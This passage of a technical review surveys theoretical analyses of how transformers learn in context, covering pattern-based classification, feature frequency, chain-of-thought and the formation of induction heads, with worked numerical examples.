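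The 2026 experiments on correlated prompts suggest that a change of this kind is necessary. A plain gradient step, starting from zero, weights each example by its label and its dot product with the query. Letey and colleagues found that softmax attention benefits considerably more than linear attention from examples that resemble the query. Their models were also trained only on regression, so the result narrows down what softmax attention can do with a prompt but does not show what a language model does with one.

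## Classification when inputs are built from relevant and irrelevant patterns

The regression analyses draw their inputs from a Gaussian distribution, in which no direction has its own meaning. Real data is usually more structured; for example, part of an image shows what the object is, and the rest is background. Theorists studying image networks built data models around this split, and several analyses of in-context learning use these models.

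In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) asked why averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks improves accuracy, and why a single network can get some of the same gain by imitating the average. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, copies of one network averaged 71.7% accuracy, ten of them together reached 76.9%, and a single imitator reached 73.7%. Averaging also helped kernel methods, whose features are fixed before training, but a single kernel model could not get the gain by imitation. When the inputs were Gaussian-like, averaging did not help the networks. The researchers concluded that an explanation needs both networks that learn features and data with the right structure. Their proof uses "multi-view" data, in which any of several features is enough to identify a class.

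Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, reduced the idea to two parts. Each of their images has two patches. One is $y\mu$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label and $\mu$ is a fixed signal vector, and the other is random noise $\xi$ orthogonal to $\mu$. Every gradient step adds only multiples of the signal and of the noise vectors in the training set, so each filter (a weight vector that the network applies to both patches) always has the form

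$$w(t) = w(0) \pm \gamma(t)\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i(t)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}.$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how far the filter has learned the signal, and $\rho_i$ measures how far it has memorized the noise in image $i$. Either process can lead the network to classify every training image correctly, but only learning the signal helps with new images. Cao and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on $n \cdot \text{SNR}^q$, where $n$ is the number of training images, SNR is the length of the signal relative to the noise, and $q > 2$ is a power in the network's activation function. The network learns the signal if this quantity is large enough and memorizes the noise if it is too small. With $q = 3$ and a signal a tenth as long as the noise, the network switches from memorizing to learning at around 1,000 training images, ignoring constants and logarithms.

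This reduction needs no symmetry in the data, but it leaves many coefficients to track, with 1,001 per filter for 1,000 images. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) extends it to the standard ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and to training sets with some wrong labels. *A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers* (2023) applies the split between relevant and irrelevant parts to attention. In its model, only some tokens of an image determine the label, and training provably concentrates the attention on those tokens.

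### Tasks defined by two patterns

In that model, the relevant tokens are the same ones for every image of a class. In-context learning is harder because what a pattern means changes from prompt to prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?*, built this into a classification problem. They fix $M_1$ relevant patterns $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ and $M_2$ irrelevant patterns $\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$, all orthogonal to one another and all of the same length $\beta$. Every input is one of each,

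$$x = \mu_j + \kappa\,\nu_k,$$

where $\kappa$ is a random number between −½ and ½.

Each task has two decisive patterns, chosen from the relevant ones. Inputs with the first are labelled +1, inputs with the second are labelled −1, and all others get a random label. Since order matters, $M_1$ relevant patterns give $M_1(M_1-1)$ tasks, so six patterns give 30. A prompt contains labelled examples from one task, followed by an unlabelled query. Each example contains one of the two decisive patterns with probability $\alpha$, and the two are equally likely. No model could predict the label of a query with neither pattern, so guarantees can only cover queries with a decisive one.

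The model has one softmax attention layer followed by a ReLU layer. The attention layer compares the query with each example to set that example's weight, then takes a weighted average of the examples, inputs and labels together. The label +1 is represented by a vector $q$ and the label −1 by $-q$. The ReLU layer turns the average into one number, whose sign is the prediction. Li and colleagues train the key, query and value matrices and the first matrix of the ReLU layer together, and fix only the sign with which each neuron enters the output. They use the hinge loss, which is zero once the output has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

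### A small prompt by hand

Suppose the task assigns +1 to $\mu_1$ and −1 to $\mu_2$, and all patterns have length 1. The query is $\mu_1 - 0.4\nu_2$, so the correct answer is +1. The prompt has four examples, and the last one has a random label because $\mu_3$ is not decisive. In the trained model, an example's score is close to some number $g$ if the example shares the query's relevant pattern, and close to zero otherwise.

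| Example | Label | Attention at $g=0$ | Attention at $g=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_1 + 0.3\nu_1$ | +1 | 0.25 | 0.948 |
| $\mu_2 - 0.2\nu_2$ | −1 | 0.25 | 0.017 |
| $\mu_2 + 0.4\nu_1$ | −1 | 0.25 | 0.017 |
| $\mu_3 + 0.1\nu_3$ | −1 | 0.25 | 0.017 |

With equal attention, the average label is −0.5 and the model gives the wrong answer, because most of the labels in the prompt are negative. The average becomes positive when $g$ exceeds $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, because the one matching example then outweighs the other three. At $g = 4$ the average is 0.90.

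The ReLU layer then has to read the label from this average. Li and colleagues prove that its important neurons all end up with the same kind of weights. The part that reads the input points along the average of all the relevant patterns, so it responds equally to each of them. The part that reads the label points along $q$ for neurons that count positively in the output, and along $-q$ for the others. With one neuron of each kind, and a response of 0.5 to any relevant pattern, the two neurons compute

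$$\text{ReLU}(0.5 + 0.90) = 1.40, \qquad \text{ReLU}(0.5 - 0.90) = 0.$$

The output is 1.40, so the prediction is +1. If the label of the first example were −1 instead, the average label would be −1 and the output −1.5. The model has not stored which label goes with $\mu_1$ and gets this entirely from the prompt.

The task does not need this layer, because one could also read the sign of the average label without any ReLU. The layer is useful because it makes the model more like a real transformer and requires the proof to cover two parts that learn at the same time.

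### How the attention comes to concentrate

Examples with the query's pattern always carry the right label, those with the other decisive pattern always carry the wrong one, and the rest carry the right one half the time. Raising the scores of matching examples therefore lowers the loss on average, so gradient descent raises them. Because the same pattern means +1 in some tasks and −1 in others, only matching each pattern with itself helps consistently. The irrelevant patterns do not help, since $\kappa$ is as often negative as positive and its effects average out.

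Li and colleagues make this precise by bounding how fast the key and query matrices amplify each direction. For a query with pattern $\mu_j$, training strengthens the part along $\mu_j$. Growth is smaller by a factor of about $M_1$ along any relevant pattern that training never pairs with $\mu_j$ in a task, and by a factor of about $M_2$ along irrelevant patterns. The growth along $\mu_j$ is proportional to the attention still going to the wrong examples, so it slows as attention concentrates on the right ones. It is also proportional to the output of the ReLU neurons, so it speeds up as that output grows.

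The ReLU layer complicates the proof because inactive neurons receive no gradient. Li and colleagues show that, by chance, a constant fraction of the neurons respond to the right combination of pattern and label from the start. These "lucky" neurons stay active for their class throughout training and grow along the directions described above. The proof then only requires that the lucky neurons push the attention in the right direction.

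If a share $\alpha/2$ of the examples match the query and their scores exceed the rest by $g$, the attention on the rest is at most

$$\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\,e^{-g}.$$

During training $g$ grows to the order of $\log M_1$, which makes this bound small. These are inequalities with unspecified constants, so they can predict how the training time grows as the problem changes, but they cannot predict a loss curve as the logistic equation for linear attention can.

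### What the theorem requires

The number of training steps that guarantees a small error is of order

$$\frac{M_1\sqrt{\log M_1}}{\eta\,(\alpha\beta)^{2/3}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The training prompts need a length of order $\log M_1/\alpha$, and test prompts only have to be long enough to contain a match. If the share of examples with a decisive pattern falls from 0.8 to 0.1, training needs about four times as many steps and prompts eight times as long. Li and colleagues measured both trends in a one-layer model, and they agreed with the theorem.

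The theorem also allows the model to train on a small share of the tasks, provided those tasks assign +1 and −1 to every relevant pattern equally often. Otherwise a pattern that was always positive in training could become associated with +1 in the weights. A ring of tasks is enough, in which the first separates $\mu_1$ from $\mu_2$, the second $\mu_2$ from $\mu_3$, and so on back to $\mu_1$. The ring uses $M_1$ of the $M_1(M_1-1)$ tasks, or one in $M_1 - 1$, which is about 1% when there are 100 relevant patterns. (The paper gives this share as $(M_1-1)^{-1/2}$, which does not match its own count.)

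A second theorem covers patterns that never appeared in training. A new relevant pattern has to be a combination of the old ones, $\mu' = k_1\mu_1 + k_2\mu_2 + \dots$, with the same length as the old ones and coefficients that sum to at least 1. New irrelevant patterns have to be combinations of the old irrelevant ones. The sum of the coefficients matters because each neuron in the ReLU layer responds to the average of the relevant patterns, so its response to $\mu'$ is proportional to that sum. In the small example, a pattern equal to the negative of the sum of the six old ones, scaled to length 1, would change the 0.5 to about −1.2. Both neurons would then be off whatever the label, and the model would give no answer.

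Because the length of $\mu'$ is fixed, nonnegative coefficients always satisfy the condition. For example, the coefficients of $(\mu_1+\mu_2)/\sqrt2$ sum to about 1.41. A combination can fail only if at least one coefficient is negative, but a small negative coefficient can be enough. The coefficients sum to 0 for $(\mu_1-\mu_2)/\sqrt2$ and to about 0.9 for $0.995\mu_1 - 0.1\mu_2$.

### Experiments on the same kind of data

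In the main experiments, Li and colleagues used six relevant and 24 irrelevant patterns of length 3, and training prompts with 20 examples. They trained the one-layer model on six of the 30 tasks and tested it on the other 24. Across runs with different numbers of patterns, the error on unseen tasks was substantial with fewer than $M_1$ training tasks and close to zero with $M_1$ or more, provided that the tasks covered every pattern with both labels. Attention concentrated on the matching examples, and the ReLU weights turned towards the predicted directions. Removing up to about 15% of the neurons did no harm as long as they had the smallest weights, as a further theorem predicts.

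They also trained a three-layer GPT-2 with two heads per layer, this time on 24 of the tasks, leaving six for testing. On new patterns, its error stayed below 1% when the coefficients summed to at least 1 and rose when the sum was smaller. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the condition is necessary. The result is suggestive, but they varied only one family of patterns, and the theorem proves only that the condition is sufficient.

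"GPT-2" here refers only to the architecture. The model was trained on the same artificial prompts as the one-layer model, not on text. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether the conclusions still hold with a few more layers and heads, but it doesn't show how a pretrained language model behaves.

When 40% of the examples in a prompt were irrelevant to the task, the transformer needed fewer examples than logistic regression, support vector machines or nearest-neighbour methods. But it had already learned from thousands of prompts which patterns can matter, while the other methods were trained from scratch on each prompt.

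### What the starting weights already contain

Before training, the key and query matrices have the same number $\delta$, at most 0.2, on the part of the diagonal that acts on the input, and zeros everywhere else. The score of an example is then $\delta^2$ times its dot product with the query, so the attention layer already compares inputs with one another. With patterns of length 3 and $\delta = 0.2$, sharing the query's relevant pattern adds 0.36 to an example's score, which gives it about 1.4 times the attention of an example that has nothing in common with the query.

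Training therefore partly amplifies a mechanism that is already there, but it must also separate relevant from irrelevant patterns, which the starting weights treat alike. The model also needs a nonzero start, because separate key and query matrices that both begin at zero never change, for the same reason as in the two-weight network. In the proof, training time scales as $\delta^{-2/3}$, so making $\delta$ eight times smaller makes training take four times as long.

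The best evidence that the head start is not essential comes from a different model, in *In-context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang, 2024), which begins with no preference for matching inputs and develops one anyway. It uses a merged key-query matrix, which can start at exactly zero, as the weights do in the model of Muşat and colleagues. Nobody has shown that the head start is unnecessary in this classification problem when the key and query matrices are separate and have ordinary random starting weights.

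### Common patterns first, rare ones later

Huang and colleagues study regression where each input is one of $K$ orthogonal unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$, which they call features, and the labels are again $w \cdot x$. Because the features are orthogonal and the entries of $w$ are independent, the label of one feature contains no information about the label of another. The problem is therefore a lookup, solved by finding an example with the query's feature and copying its label.

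Two kinds of coefficient describe the attention. For a query with feature $v_k$, $A_k$ is the score of examples with the same feature, and $B_{k,n}$ is the score of examples with feature $v_n$. All start at zero. If $a_n$ is the total attention on examples with feature $v_n$, and $p_k$ is the probability that the query has feature $v_k$, a gradient step changes $A_k$ by $\eta$ times

$$p_k\, a_k\Big(\sum_{m\neq k} a_m^2 + (1-a_k)^2\Big),$$

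averaged over prompts. This is never negative, so $A_k$ only grows. The scores $B_{k,n}$ can move either way.

When all features are about equally frequent, they are learned at about the same time. Learning is less even when one feature is common and many are rare. Huang and colleagues ran an experiment with three features, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, of frequencies 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The equations for its first step are easy to evaluate if each prompt has exactly these proportions. For a query with the common feature $v_1$, the score of matching examples rises at a rate of 0.038. For a query with the rare feature $v_2$, it rises at only 0.015, while the score of $v_1$ falls faster, at 0.019, and the score of $v_3$ rises at 0.005. So the model first learns to ignore the common feature, and some of the attention this frees goes to the wrong rare one. In the experiment, the attention on $v_1$ likewise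 fell and the attention on $v_3$ grew between epochs 10 and 100, and $v_2$ took over only later.

For a large number of features, the proof divides the learning of a rare feature into four phases:

1. The score of the common feature falls to about $-\tfrac12\log K$, while the others barely change.
2. This fall nearly stops, and the score of the matching feature catches up in size, reaching $\tfrac12 \log K$.
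3. The matching score grows to $\log K$, and matching examples now receive a substantial share of the attention.
4. The attention on them approaches 1 and the error approaches its minimum.

The bound on training time grows roughly as $K^2\log K$ for rare features but does not depend on $K$ for the common feature.

Part of the common feature's lead exists before training. In the three-feature experiment, equal attention to every example already puts 80% of the weight on the common feature. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the initial error is 0.06 for common queries and 1.46 for rare ones. Frequency affects only how fast the model learns a feature here, because $w$ is new in every prompt and leaves no lasting label to memorize. Frequent words in a language often do have such a label.

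### Nonlinear functions

Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, replaced the linear labels with a broad class of nonlinear functions and no longer required the features to be orthogonal, only a certain distance $\Delta$ apart. As before, the merged matrix starts at zero and the attention ends up on examples with the query's feature.

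How fast this happens depends on how steep the functions are, measured by the Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much the output can change per unit of distance. The training time is proportional to $1/(L\Delta)^2$ up to logarithms, so functions twice as steep take about a quarter of the time. Steeper functions give different features more distinct labels, so attending to the wrong example raises the loss more. Above a threshold for $L$, a slow final phase appears and the bound gains a factor of $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the desired accuracy. In experiments with cosine functions, the loss approached zero in two phases by epoch 250 for $L = 0.1$, and in three phases by epoch 200 for $L = 1$.

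The theorem covers nonlinear functions only in a limited sense, because the analysis treats every input as exactly equal to one of the $K$ features. Only the function's values at those $K$ points matter, and the model can copy them without learning anything about the function's shape between them.

### Several steps of reasoning

Copying from a matching example also works for a chain of steps. In *Training Nonlinear Transformers for Chain-of-Thought Inference* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a task is a sequence of functions that each turn one pattern into another. The examples in a chain-of-thought prompt show every intermediate result, and the model solves the query one step at a time. In ordinary in-context learning, the examples show only the first input and the final answer.

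The model has one attention layer, whose merged matrix starts from tiny random numbers, and no ReLU layer. During training, attention first moves away from parts of the examples that belong to a different step, then concentrates on parts with the same input pattern as the current step. The bound on training time grows as $\alpha^{-2}$, where $\alpha$ is now the share of examples that match the query. This is faster than the $\alpha^{-2/3}$ growth for classification. However, the condition on new patterns is weaker. They only need to overlap partly with the span of the old ones, and their coefficients can have any sum. This fits the explanation that the earlier condition comes from the ReLU layer.

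Li, Lu and colleagues also show how leaving out the intermediate steps can mislead the model. In their example, the correct path from pattern 1 is to stay at 1 and then move to 2, but some of the examples in the prompt contain errors. In the first step, 60% of those that start at 1 correctly stay there and 40% move to 2. In the second step, 60% of those at 1 correctly move to 2 and the rest stay at 1, while 80% of those at 2 move to 1. The majority is right at every step on the query's path. But of all the examples that start at 1, $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ end at 1, the wrong answer. A model given only first inputs and final answers copies this majority and fails, and longer prompts make it fail more reliably. In the experiments, the error without intermediate steps stayed high in such cases however many examples the prompt contained. The comparison somewhat favours chain-of-thought,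 because the model had trained only on prompts that showed the steps.

A three-layer model with two heads per layer, trained on two-step tasks, had at least one head in each layer with the predicted attention.

### Queries without a match in the prompt

All of these models depend on finding an example that shares the query's pattern. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Representations*, describe the mechanism in the models of Huang and colleagues and of Li and colleagues as copy-paste, and point out that real prompts are often too short to contain a match for every possible query. For example, the few-shot prompt that ends in "chien →" contains no match because neither of its examples translates that word.

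Yang and colleagues therefore studied prompts that label only a few of $K$ possible inputs. The labels come from a weighted sum of $m$ fixed functions of the input, with new weights in every prompt, so the labels shown contain information about the missing ones. They proved that gradient descent on a layer with several softmax heads reaches the lowest possible loss. The trained layer predicts the missing labels by ridge regression on the $m$ functions, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

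The layer does much more than copy labels, because it can infer one that the prompt does not show. But it can do this only for inputs whose labels it was trained to predict. The same inputs appear with labels in every prompt, and the layer has separate trained weights for each of the $K$ inputs whose labels it may have to predict.

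## An induction head described by three coefficients

In nearly all the theoretical models so far, each example reaches the attention layer as one vector that contains both the input and its label. In text, an item and its label are usually separate tokens, so a model first has to connect them. An induction head does this with two layers of attention.

In the prompt "cat red dog blue fox green dog", a colour follows each animal, and the model has to predict the colour for the final "dog".

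1. In the first layer, each colour attends to the token just before it and stores a copy. The vector at "blue" now also contains "dog", while "red" has a copy of "cat" and "green" a copy of "fox".
2. In the second layer, the query at the final "dog" matches any token that has stored a copy of "dog". Only "blue" has one, so the final position attends to "blue" and fetches it.
3. The output layer turns the fetched vector into the prediction "blue".

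A separate number can describe how strongly a model carries out each step. These numbers are the previous-item coefficient for step 1, the matching coefficient for step 2 and the output coefficient for step 3. Muşat and colleagues asked whether these three numbers are enough to describe ordinary training.

They trained a standard two-layer transformer, with about 34 million weights and no feed-forward layers, on lists of eight pairs. They then rewrote its matrices in terms of the token and position vectors, so that each entry showed how strongly one token or position responds to another. Every matrix had a single diagonal line of large entries that stood out from the noise. In the first layer, each position attended to the one before it. In the second, each token attended to positions that had stored a copy of that token, and the output layer returned whatever the second layer had retrieved.

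### A model with $28D^2$ weights

To explain this structure, Muşat and colleagues simplified the task and the model. Each prompt has $N$ items $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and $N$ labels $b_1, \dots, b_N$, all random vectors of $D$ numbers. They are drawn anew for every prompt, so memorizing them doesn't help the model. Item $i$ also has a random position vector $p_i$, and its label has the position vector $Mp_i$, where the fixed matrix $M$ swaps the first and second halves of a vector. A model that learns $M$ can find the item that belongs to each label. The prompt ends with a query, which repeats one of the items without a position vector. The model must output that item's label, and the loss is the squared distance between its output and the correct label.

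The model has two attention heads, one per layer, with merged key-query matrices and no value matrices. Each layer appends its output to a token's vector instead of adding it, so information from different sources stays separate. The vector starts with $2D$ numbers, half for content and half for position, and grows to $4D$ after the first layer and $8D$ after the second. The two key-query matrices and the output matrix therefore have $4D^2$, $16D^2$ and $8D^2$ entries, or $28D^2$ in total.

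### Why symmetry leaves 19 coefficients

Because the data are isotropic, applying the same rotation or reflection $E$ to every item and label leaves the average gradient unchanged.

One can also work out directly what $E$ does to the gradient. Consider the block of a key-query matrix that compares the content of two tokens. Its gradient is a weighted sum of products $x_i x_j^\top$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are content vectors and the weight measures how much the loss depends on the score between them. Suppose that every content block is currently a multiple of the identity matrix. The scores then depend on content only through dot products, which $E$ leaves unchanged. The attention stays the same, the output turns together with the correct label, and the loss does not change. The only effect is that each $x_i x_j^\top$ becomes $E x_i x_j^\top E^\top$. The average gradient $G$ of the block therefore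 satisfies

$$G = E\,G\,E^\top \quad\text{for every rotation or reflection } E.$$

In two dimensions, two choices of $E$ are enough to determine the form of $G$. Write

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{bmatrix}.$$

Flipping the sign of the second entry of every vector turns $G$ into

$$\begin{bmatrix} a & -b \\ -c & d \end{bmatrix}.$$

Since $G$ must stay the same, $b = -b$ and $c = -c$, so both are zero. Swapping the two entries of every vector exchanges $a$ and $d$, so these must be equal. That leaves $G = aI$, a multiple of the identity. In more dimensions, flipping the sign of one entry at a time makes every off-diagonal entry zero, and swapping pairs of entries makes the diagonal entries equal.

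(Both of these operations are reflections, and in two dimensions the proof needs them. Rotations alone would also allow a matrix that turns every vector by 90 degrees. Gaussian data has both symmetries.)

Position vectors have less symmetry because $M$ relates their two halves. With $D = 2$, $M$ swaps the two entries. The proof cannot flip the sign of only one entry, because that would break the link between an item's position and its label's. It can still swap the entries, which requires $a = d$ and $b = c$ and gives $G = aI + bM$, with two coefficients instead of one.

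If a block $G$ compares content with position, flipping the sign of all position vectors and leaving the content alone changes $G$ to $-G$. So $G$ must be zero.

Counting the blocks gives the total:

| Matrix | Content blocks, one coefficient each | Position blocks, two coefficients each | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Second attention layer | 4 | 4 | 12 |
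| Output layer | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The second layer has more blocks because each token now has its own content and position plus the content and position that the first layer fetched. The output layer has no position coefficients because a label consists only of content.

The average gradient of weights of this form has the same form, so these weights make up an invariant subspace, which includes zero weights. The proof assumes the population loss. Training on random batches adds noise, but Muşat and colleagues still found the predicted structure with batches of 512 prompts.

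### From 19 coefficients to three

Because the symmetry argument does not determine which of the 19 coefficients will grow, Muşat and colleagues trained the model with $D = 32$ and $N = 16$, which gives it 28,672 weights, and plotted all 19. Three became much larger than the rest, and the loss fell as they rose. These three correspond to the steps of the induction head: the coefficient of $M$ in the first layer, the second-layer coefficient for comparing the query's content with content fetched by the first layer, and the output-layer coefficient for reading content fetched by the second layer.

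Muşat and colleagues then repeated the training with only these three coefficients free to change. The loss curve was very similar but dropped slightly earlier. The other 16 coefficients are therefore not needed for the induction head to form, at least at the few sizes they tried.

This is an experimental result, and nobody has proved that the other 16 coefficients must stay small. Some of them can lower the loss slightly. Early in training, for instance, the model outputs an average of all the tokens in the prompt, and one of the 16 coefficients can remove the query's own item from this average. With 16 pairs, that would lower the loss by only about 0.1% of its starting value. The others plausibly matter as little, but a proof would have to show that their effects stay small throughout training.

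### Why the output comes first and the previous item last

To work out the timing of the three steps, Muşat and colleagues assume that only the three coefficients can change, that all the vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and that the query always repeats the last item in the list. The model can't use this last regularity by always attending to the same place, because the position vectors are random. These assumptions let them write down the loss exactly.

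Call the coefficients $c_{\text{prev}}$, $c_{\text{match}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$. In the first layer, the correct label attends to the $2N-1$ tokens before it. (In this version, tokens do not attend to themselves.) The share that goes to its own item is

$$r = \frac{e^{c_{\text{prev}}}}{e^{c_{\text{prev}}} + 2N - 2}.$$

In the second layer, the query's score for the correct label is $c_{\text{match}}\, r$, and its scores for all other tokens are zero. The share of the query's attention on the correct label is therefore

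$$A = \frac{e^{c_{\text{match}} r}}{e^{c_{\text{match}} r} + 2N - 1}.$$

The output is $c_{\text{out}}$ times the weighted average of the tokens, so the loss is

$$L = 1 - 2c_{\text{out}}A + c_{\text{out}}^2\left(A^2 + \frac{(1-A)^2}{2N-1}\right).$$

With three pairs and the output coefficient fixed at 1, these formulas give:

| Previous-item coefficient | Matching coefficient | Attention on the correct label | Loss |
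|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.399 | 0.433 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.986 | 0.0002 |

Raising only the previous-item coefficient does not help, because the second layer does not use the copies that the first layer has stored. Raising only the matching coefficient helps because an untrained first layer spreads its attention evenly. The correct label therefore stores an average of everything before it, including a faint copy of the right item, which the second layer can learn to match.

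If the output coefficient is zero, the loss is 1 whatever the attention does, so neither of the other two coefficients has any gradient at the start. The output coefficient does have one, because even the plain average of all the tokens contains the correct label. While attention is still even,

$$\frac{dc_{\text{out}}}{dt} = \frac{1 - c_{\text{out}}}{N}.$$

The correct label makes up only $1/(2N)$ of the average, so longer lists give a weaker gradient. The output coefficient reaches ½ after about $0.69N$ units of time, but this lowers the loss only from 1 to $1 - 1/(2N)$, so the predictions barely improve.

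The matching coefficient grows more slowly because its gradient contains two small factors. The faint copy of the right item has a strength of $1/(2N-1)$, and a small increase in the score for one of $2N$ tokens raises the attention on that token by about $1/(2N)$ of the increase. Once the output coefficient is near 1, the matching coefficient grows at a rate of about $1/(2N^2)$.

The growth rate of the previous-item coefficient is

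$$\frac{dc_{\text{prev}}}{dt} = c_{\text{match}}\,\frac{2N-2}{e^{c_{\text{prev}}}+2N-2}\,\frac{dc_{\text{match}}}{dt}.$$

The previous-item coefficient grows more slowly than the matching coefficient as long as the matching coefficient is below 1. For long lists, the fraction in the middle is close to 1, so the previous-item coefficient is about half the square of the matching coefficient. When the matching coefficient reaches ½, the previous-item coefficient is only about ⅛.

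Muşat and colleagues count a coefficient as having emerged once it exceeds ½. They prove that for a long list of $N$ pairs, the output coefficient emerges first, after a time proportional to $N$. The matching coefficient emerges next and the previous-item coefficient last, both after times proportional to $N^2$. Solving their equations for large $N$ gives times of about $0.69N$, $0.96N^2$ and $1.71N^2$, in that order. For 100 pairs, these are 69, 9,600 and 17,100 units of time.

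The threshold of ½ is arbitrary, and they misleadingly call crossing it the moment when in-context learning emerges. When the last coefficient crosses it in the 100-pair example, the model does not yet solve the task at all, because the correct label still receives only 0.504% of the query's attention, compared with 0.500% at the start.

However, the time of the drop in the loss also scales quadratically. During the plateau, the matching coefficient grows at a rate of about $e^{c_{\text{prev}}}/(2N^2)$, so each of the two coefficients speeds up the other. In the limit of long lists, this feedback makes both shoot up at a time of about $2.5N^2$, or 25,000 units for 100 pairs. The loss drops then, and the drop is short compared with the plateau.

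In simulations, the emergence times followed the predicted pattern. But Muşat and colleagues ran these simulations with orthogonal vectors and only the three coefficients free, so the agreement confirms the calculation without testing its assumptions. The full 19-coefficient model might scale differently. The merged key-query matrices could matter too, since Zhang and colleagues found that separating them considerably lengthens the plateaus in linear attention. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that context length and batch size together predict when induction heads form in real pretraining.

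### Reddy's model of the sudden drop

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) had already described an induction head with three coefficients. Reddy chose them by hand to explain why in-context learning appears suddenly, whereas Muşat and colleagues derived the form of the weights from the symmetry of their data.

Reddy trained a two-layer attention model with a three-layer classifier on top. Each prompt had eight item-label pairs, and there were 32 possible labels. Accuracy on new items first rose slowly and then jumped to nearly 100%. In the slow phase, the model learned to pick one of the labels in the prompt at random, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. The two attention patterns of an induction head appeared only at the jump.

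To test whether these patterns cause the jump, Reddy replaced the attention layers with a minimal version that had three trainable coefficients, which were the previous-item coefficient, the matching coefficient, and a third that controlled how much the query attends to labels in general. The classifier still trained as before. This small model also had a sudden jump, and fixing the third coefficient at zero did not remove it. The two remaining coefficients and the classifier also reproduced how the full model's learning depended on the training data. This is good evidence that the induction head causes the jump in this task.

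For the theory, Reddy then replaced the classifier with a single output coefficient, which gives the same three coefficients as in the model of Muşat and colleagues. With $C$ possible labels, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (C-N)e^{-z'}\right),$$

where

$$z = \frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2N}\,c_{\text{out}}, \qquad z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}\,c_{\text{out}}, \qquad y = c_{\text{match}}\,\frac{e^{c_{\text{prev}}}}{e^{c_{\text{prev}}}+N}.$$

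Here $z$ is the correct label's advantage over the other labels in the prompt, and $z'$ is its advantage over labels that are not in the prompt. Before the attention layers have learned anything, $y = 0$ and therefore $z = 0$. During this slow phase, raising the output coefficient increases only $z'$, so the model can rule out the absent labels but cannot choose among those present. As the output coefficient grows, so do the gradients of the other two coefficients, until those coefficients rise quickly and the loss drops. The previous-item coefficient is inside an exponential whose result is inside another exponential, and Reddy attributes the steepness of the drop to this nesting.

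The model makes a prediction that Reddy could test. At the start, the output coefficient grows at a rate of

$$\frac{C-N}{C(2N+1)},$$

which is about 0.044 for 32 labels and eight pairs. If every prompt contains all the possible labels, $C = N$ and the rate is zero. There are no absent labels to rule out, so training loses the easy first step that leads to the others. Reddy trained the minimal attention model with eight possible labels and eight pairs per prompt. Only two of six runs learned the task, and the other four settled slowly on a worse solution. The full model was also unreliable in this case.

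The model of Muşat and colleagues can't get stuck in this way. Its labels are new random vectors in every prompt, so outputting their average is always better than outputting zero, and the output coefficient always has a gradient. Whether training has an easy first step therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture. Reddy also notes that many language models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them (weight tying). This may align the output layer with the labels from the start and make the slow phase unnecessary.

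### Weights as associative memories

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) found the same order of learning in a model trained on sequences of characters. They generated the sequences from how often each character follows another in a sample of Shakespeare, except after a few "trigger" characters. Within a sequence, the same character always followed a given trigger, but that character changed from sequence to sequence. A two-layer transformer predicted these characters with at least 95% accuracy after their first appearance, whereas a one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

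Bietti and colleagues describe each weight matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors. For input vectors $u_i$ and output vectors $v_j$, such a memory has the form

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top.$$

If the input vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ returns the sum of the vectors stored with $u_i$, each multiplied by its strength $\alpha_{ij}$. Random vectors with many entries are nearly orthogonal, so this works approximately for them too. An induction head consists of three such memories. The first layer links each position to the one before it, the second links each character to the stored copy of that character, and the output matrix links each fetched character to the prediction of that character.

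Bietti and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which only these three matrices train. The other weights keep their random starting values or are fixed in advance. To find the order of learning, they froze some of the three matrices for the first 300 steps. The key-query matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen. The output matrix could learn the right associations by itself, even while attention was nearly even and predictions were poor. The second layer was easier to train with the first layer frozen than the first was with the second frozen.

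They also proved that three gradient steps can build the induction head, with one each on the output matrix, the second layer and the first layer. The output step works because the correct character is always somewhere in the sequence, while any other character appears only as often as usual. Averaged over many sequences, this difference makes the correct associations stronger than the wrong ones by a factor of about the vocabulary size.

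Bietti and colleagues chose the order of the steps in this proof, so they show that each layer can learn once the later ones have, but not that all three would follow this order if they trained together. The proof also assumes a vocabulary that is large compared with the length of the sequence, whereas their experiments used a vocabulary of 65 characters and sequences of 256. The freezing experiments are therefore better evidence for the order than the theorem is. Muşat and colleagues let all three coefficients change at once and derive the order, but they had to assume that the other 16 do not matter.

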